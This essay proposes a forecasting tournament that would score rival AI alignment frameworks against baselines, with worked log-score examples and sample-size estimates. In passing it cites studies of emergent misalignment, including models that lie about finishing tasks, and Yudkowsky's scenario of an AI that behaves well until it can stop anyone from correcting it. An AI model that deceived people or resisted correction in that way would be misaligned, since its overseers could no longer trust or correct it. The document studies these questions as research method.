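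Christiano also wrote down in advance that he might raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold. Any contest between frameworks could copy this practice, since it prevents people from deciding how much a result matters only after seeing it.

### A tournament that scores frameworks

A single bet is weak evidence for one worldview over another, but a forecasting tournament could include many questions and score the frameworks separately from their supporters. The design proposed below combines methods social scientists already use, but nobody appears to have run such a tournament for alignment.

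The organisers first decide which experiments to run. For example, they might train a model on answers that flatter users, then ask whether it lies about finishing tasks at least 5 percentage points more often than the same model trained on neutral answers. Each question has to specify the model, the training data, the control, the test and the threshold. Otherwise, the experimenters could choose between very different results, such as the 20% and 6% rates of misalignment in GPT-4o. They should also repeat each training run several times to see how much the result varies by chance. Bansal and colleagues could not measure this variation because they tried each idea only once.

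The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a register of planned experiments, ideally linked to a journal that guarantees publication whatever the results. The register could supply the tournament with experiments and prevent dull or inconvenient results from going unreported.

Forecasters should see the protocol but no draft of the paper. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that a finished paper's results are easy to guess, because the introduction prepares readers for them and authors usually write up methods that worked. Among his own papers, he found only two in which he could have predicted the results of the first algorithm he tried.

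Next, the supporters of each framework write down a probability for every experiment and explain how they derived it. It would help to ask for both the probability that the framework implies and the one they personally believe. They can also state that the framework implies no prediction about a particular experiment. *SciPredict* (2026) suggests that experts can judge well which results are predictable. Human experts were right about only 20% of questions on experiments in the natural sciences, but they were right about 80% of the questions they had rated most predictable and 5% of those they had rated least predictable.

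Several outsiders then read the same description of the framework and derive their own probabilities, without seeing the supporters' numbers or each other's. A dispute on LessWrong shows why both groups are needed. One participant wrote that his model would probably make the same short-term predictions as Turner's. Turner disagreed, and argued that if human values are as complex and fragile as some theorists claim, it should have been extremely hard to get GPT-4 to help people. GPT-4 had already been released, so they could no longer find out what either would have derived beforehand.

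Outside derivations would take a lot of work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five experts spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction. At that rate, predicting the results of 96 experiments under each of three frameworks would take more than 216 hours, plus time to read about the frameworks.

The tournament also needs three baselines:

- The base rate is the share of comparable past experiments in which the answer was yes.
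- A generalist panel consists of experienced forecasters who read the protocols but don't work from any alignment framework.
- A language model receives the same protocols and gives its own probabilities.

Leakage is a particular problem for the language model, because the results may have been in its training data. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one participant noted that most of the papers came out before most of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Another doubted that the models had memorised the papers and worried more about how few there were. Researchers can prevent leakage by collecting all the forecasts before running the experiments.

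An independent group then dates and seals the forecasts so that nobody can revise them or read a rival's. Shah's experience shows why this matters. He once gave a talk about experimental results that confused him, and many people in the room explained why he should have expected them. He later discovered that one of his team's methods was unreliable in their setting. When the team replaced it, the results matched his original expectation.

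Finally, the organisers calculate the log score of each forecast and subtract the baseline's score. They limit probabilities to between 1% and 99% so that one overconfident forecast can't produce an infinite loss. If a framework implies no prediction about an experiment, the organisers assign it the baseline's probability, so it scores zero for that experiment.

### An invented example

Suppose the organisers run four experiments and the answers are yes, no, yes and yes. The base rate gives a 0.6 probability of "yes" for each experiment. The table shows the probabilities of "yes" from three invented frameworks, with each forecast's gain or loss relative to the base rate in brackets.

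| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Base rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Framework A | 0.9 (+0.58) | 0.2 (+1.00) | 0.8 (+0.42) | 0.7 (+0.22) | +2.22 |
| Framework B | 0.6 (0) | 0.5 (+0.32) | 0.6 (0) | 0.5 (−0.26) | +0.06 |
| Framework C | 0.95 (+0.66) | 0.9 (−2.00) | 0.3 (−1.00) | 0.9 (+0.58) | −1.75 |

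In experiment 2, framework A gave "no" a probability of 0.8 and the base rate gave it 0.4, so A gains log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 1 bit. Framework C gave "no" a probability of 0.1, a quarter of the base rate's, so it loses 2 bits.

Multiplying the probabilities is another way to read the totals. A's forecasts gave this exact series of answers a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 40%, while the base rate gave it 8.6%. The ratio is 4.7, and log₂(4.7) is about 2.2. Someone who had thought A's forecasts and the base rate equally likely to be right should now be about 82% confident in A's forecasts.

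B's forecasts are so close to the base rate that the four experiments provide almost no evidence about B. C's supporters were more confident than A's about experiments 1 and 4 and were right about both, which gained C 1.25 bits, but C lost 3 bits on the other two. If its supporters had declined to forecast experiment 2, C would have finished with a gain of 0.25 bits. Supporters must therefore decide before the results arrive which experiments to forecast.

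Framework A could also have been lucky. If the true chance of "yes" was 60% every time, this series would still occur about once in 12 attempts, and the more frameworks a tournament includes, the more likely it is that at least one will do this well by chance.

### How many experiments are enough

Suppose a framework's forecasts really are better than the base rate by an average of 0.2 bits per experiment. The gain varies from one experiment to the next, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The number of experiments needed for the expected gain to be about two standard errors from zero is:

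experiments = (1.96 × spread ÷ average gain)² = (1.96 × 1 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96

Even with 96 experiments, the framework would fail the test about half of the time because random variation would push its measured gain below the threshold. The organisers would need about 196 experiments to give it an 80% chance of passing.

Researchers would need fewer experiments if they chose ones on which a framework's forecasts differ sharply from the base rate. The table assumes that the base-rate forecast is always 60% and that the framework's probability is always correct.

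| Framework's probability | Average gain in bits | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.03 | 338 |
| 85% | 0.21 | 39 |
| 95% | 0.48 | 11 |

These figures are optimistic for real frameworks because their probabilities will sometimes be wrong. They also show that the IMO bet could not have been expected to settle much. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, his expected gain over Christiano was only 0.05 bits, and they would have needed about 270 independent bets at those odds. He gained a full bit because the less likely outcome happened.

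Alignment experiments are often related, which makes the problem worse. If eight experiments use the same training data, a framework that is wrong about the data may be wrong about all eight. A standard correction divides the number of experiments by 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. If 96 experiments fall into 12 groups of eight, and the gains within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the experiments provide about as much information as 21 independent ones (96 ÷ 4.5).

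To address this problem, the organisers would do better to spread the experiments over different models, kinds of training and laboratories, and to check whether a framework still leads when they leave out any one group. Testing the same few models on more behaviours won't solve it, because the questions would still involve models with the same training data, as many did in the benchmark by Chen, Lee and colleagues.

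The comparison should also allow for the number of frameworks. If a tournament included ten frameworks that were no better than the base rate, and their scores were independent, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would beat the base rate by 1.96 standard errors or more. A second round with new experiments would usually expose a lucky winner.

### Frameworks that make no commitment about current models

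Many arguments about alignment concern systems much more capable than current ones. One LessWrong commenter defended Yudkowsky's position with an analogy to space travel. Someone might predict from physics that humans will eventually send a probe to the Moon, but not what rockets will be able to do in five years. Another commenter argued that nobody should judge a theory of Go by its predictions about chess.

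This is a reasonable defence, and the tournament allows for it by giving such a framework the baseline's probability. But the framework's supporters then can't count current results in its favour. The commenter who made the comparison with Go agreed that successful predictions about current models shouldn't count for the theory either. Supporters who cite emergent misalignment as confirmation, but decline to forecast the next experiment of the same kind, are being inconsistent.

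Some claims about future systems can be turned into conditional forecasts. A participant in one discussion expected training on human ratings to fail for opaque systems that are highly agentic and understand their own situation well. Organisers could define tests for those properties and ask forecasters whether the training will fail for the first model that passes them. They would have to agree on the tests beforehand, or supporters of the claim could respond to each failed prediction by saying the model wasn't agentic enough.

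Yudkowsky has a stronger reason for doubt. He thinks researchers won't see anything analogous to the full problem until they are nearly out of time. If an AI system would behave well until it was strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it, years of good behaviour would be equally consistent with his view and a more optimistic one. A tournament on safe experiments can't settle that disagreement. It can only test other claims people make when they explain why they expect such a system, such as claims about how training shapes a model's goals.

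### Does the framework deserve the credit?

A supporter may forecast well because she has run many similar experiments, whatever she thinks about alignment in general. Yudkowsky saw this problem in his own forecasts, since he and Christiano would both have consulted the data instead of deriving a number from their worldviews. He thought betting would be easier if they couldn't look at graphs over time and had only the values for two early years.

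Tournament organisers could do something similar by withholding results from related experiments in one part of the contest. The outsiders' forecasts provide another check. If supporters beat the base rate but outsiders who apply the same framework don't, the supporters' advantage probably comes from experience or from ideas they haven't written down. If the outsiders also beat the base rate, they may just be good forecasters, so they should forecast some experiments without the framework too. If they do better with the framework, that would be much stronger evidence that it is informative.

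Outsiders could also forecast badly because they misunderstood the framework. The organisers can reduce this risk by letting supporters correct factual errors in the outsiders' written reasoning before anyone runs the experiments. The supporters should not see the outsiders' probabilities, though, because they might push the outsiders towards their own forecasts.

### Who chooses the experiments

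The choice of experiments could decide which framework wins the comparison. Researchers disagree about which experiments matter as well as what they will find. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected MIRI researchers to find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would. His example was whether larger models handle data unlike their training data better or worse than smaller ones. He had predicted worse and learned something from being wrong. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer had any clear relevance to his model of the alignment problem.

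If Steinhardt chose all the experiments, Yudkowsky could dismiss the results as irrelevant. But Yudkowsky was interested in work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because it might show what a model had actually learned when its developers tried to teach it to avoid violence.

A fair tournament could let each framework's supporters nominate the same number of experiments, then draw the rest at random from a list that everyone has approved. All the supporters would rate every experiment's relevance before the forecasts are due. Predicting the results of experiments that rivals nominated is a harder test, so the organisers would report each framework's scores on those experiments separately from its scores on its own supporters' nominations. A framework that gains 0.5 bits per experiment on its supporters' nominations and nothing elsewhere may still be informative about a narrow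 set of questions.

This arrangement can still favour a group of similar frameworks, because together they would nominate more experiments than a single rival. The organisers could avoid this by counting closely related frameworks as one when they allocate nominations.

### Strange results that nobody predicted

Failing to predict a single odd result is weak evidence against a framework. After the discovery of emergent misalignment, one LessWrong commenter wrote that it was the kind of thing he would have predicted, because he had always expected training to generalise in crazy ways. Another replied that the details mattered, since the models behaved like cartoon villains, characters familiar from their training text, when people had expected misaligned AI to be alien and hard to understand.

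The log score can give credit for both kinds of expectation. Suppose narrow training could have 100 equally plausible odd side effects, and an experiment will produce at most one of them. Supporters of framework X think there is a 70% chance of some odd effect, so they give each one 0.7%. Supporters of framework Y think the chance is 10%, so they give each one 0.1%. If the model starts acting like a cartoon villain, which is one of the 100 effects, X's supporters score log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 bits more than Y's, although neither group predicted that particular effect. Supporters of a third framework who had given that effect a 5% chance would score about 2.8 bits more than X's.

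The commenter's broad expectation would therefore have earned credit if he had recorded it with a probability. He would also have risked losing credit, because in most experiments a model may do nothing strange. To measure both kinds of knowledge, the organisers could first ask whether any unrelated behaviour will change by more than a stated amount, and then which one.

A framework can also recover from a bad miss. If its supporters gave 10% to an outcome that happened, and the base rate gave it 40%, they lose 2 bits relative to the base rate. They would regain that over ten experiments with an average gain of 0.2 bits. Repeated misses in the same direction are more serious because they suggest that the framework, or the way people apply it, is wrong about something general.

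### If no framework beats the baselines

The organisers would first need to check whether the tournament was large enough to detect a useful advantage. Suppose a framework gains an average of 0.05 bits over 96 independent experiments, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so the framework might offer no advantage or the full 0.2 bits that the organisers hoped to detect. With 400 experiments and the same average, the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.15, and the organisers could conclude that any advantage was smaller than 0.2 bits.

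How to interpret a failure also depends on how the other forecasters did. If the generalist panel and the language model beat the base rate but the frameworks didn't, the experiments were at least partly predictable, and the frameworks, as people applied them, didn't capture what made them predictable. If nobody beat the base rate, the experiments may have been too unpredictable for any forecaster. Repeating the training runs would help to check this. If identical runs often produce different results, chance accounts for much of the error. If the results are nearly always the same, all the forecasters missed something they could have known in advance.

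A framework might also beat the base rate and the panel but lose to the language model. This failure would be much less damaging, because the model may itself have used the framework, and the framework's forecasts might still improve the model's.

If a framework's forecasts clearly failed to beat the base rate in a large tournament, that would weaken the claim that the framework helps people predict how current models respond to training. Developers would then have little reason to rely on it when choosing between training methods, unless they had other evidence for it. Supporters who had made definite predictions for most of the experiments would also have to explain why their framework should work better for future systems than for current ones.

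The framework could still be true despite this failure, because the outsiders may have applied it badly, or its claims may be too general to imply accurate probabilities without further assumptions. The failure also would not show that advanced AI will be safe, because the base rate doesn't describe what more capable systems will do. A forecaster can beat every framework on this year's experiments by answering 60% each time and still have no idea what will happen when developers train a very different kind of system.
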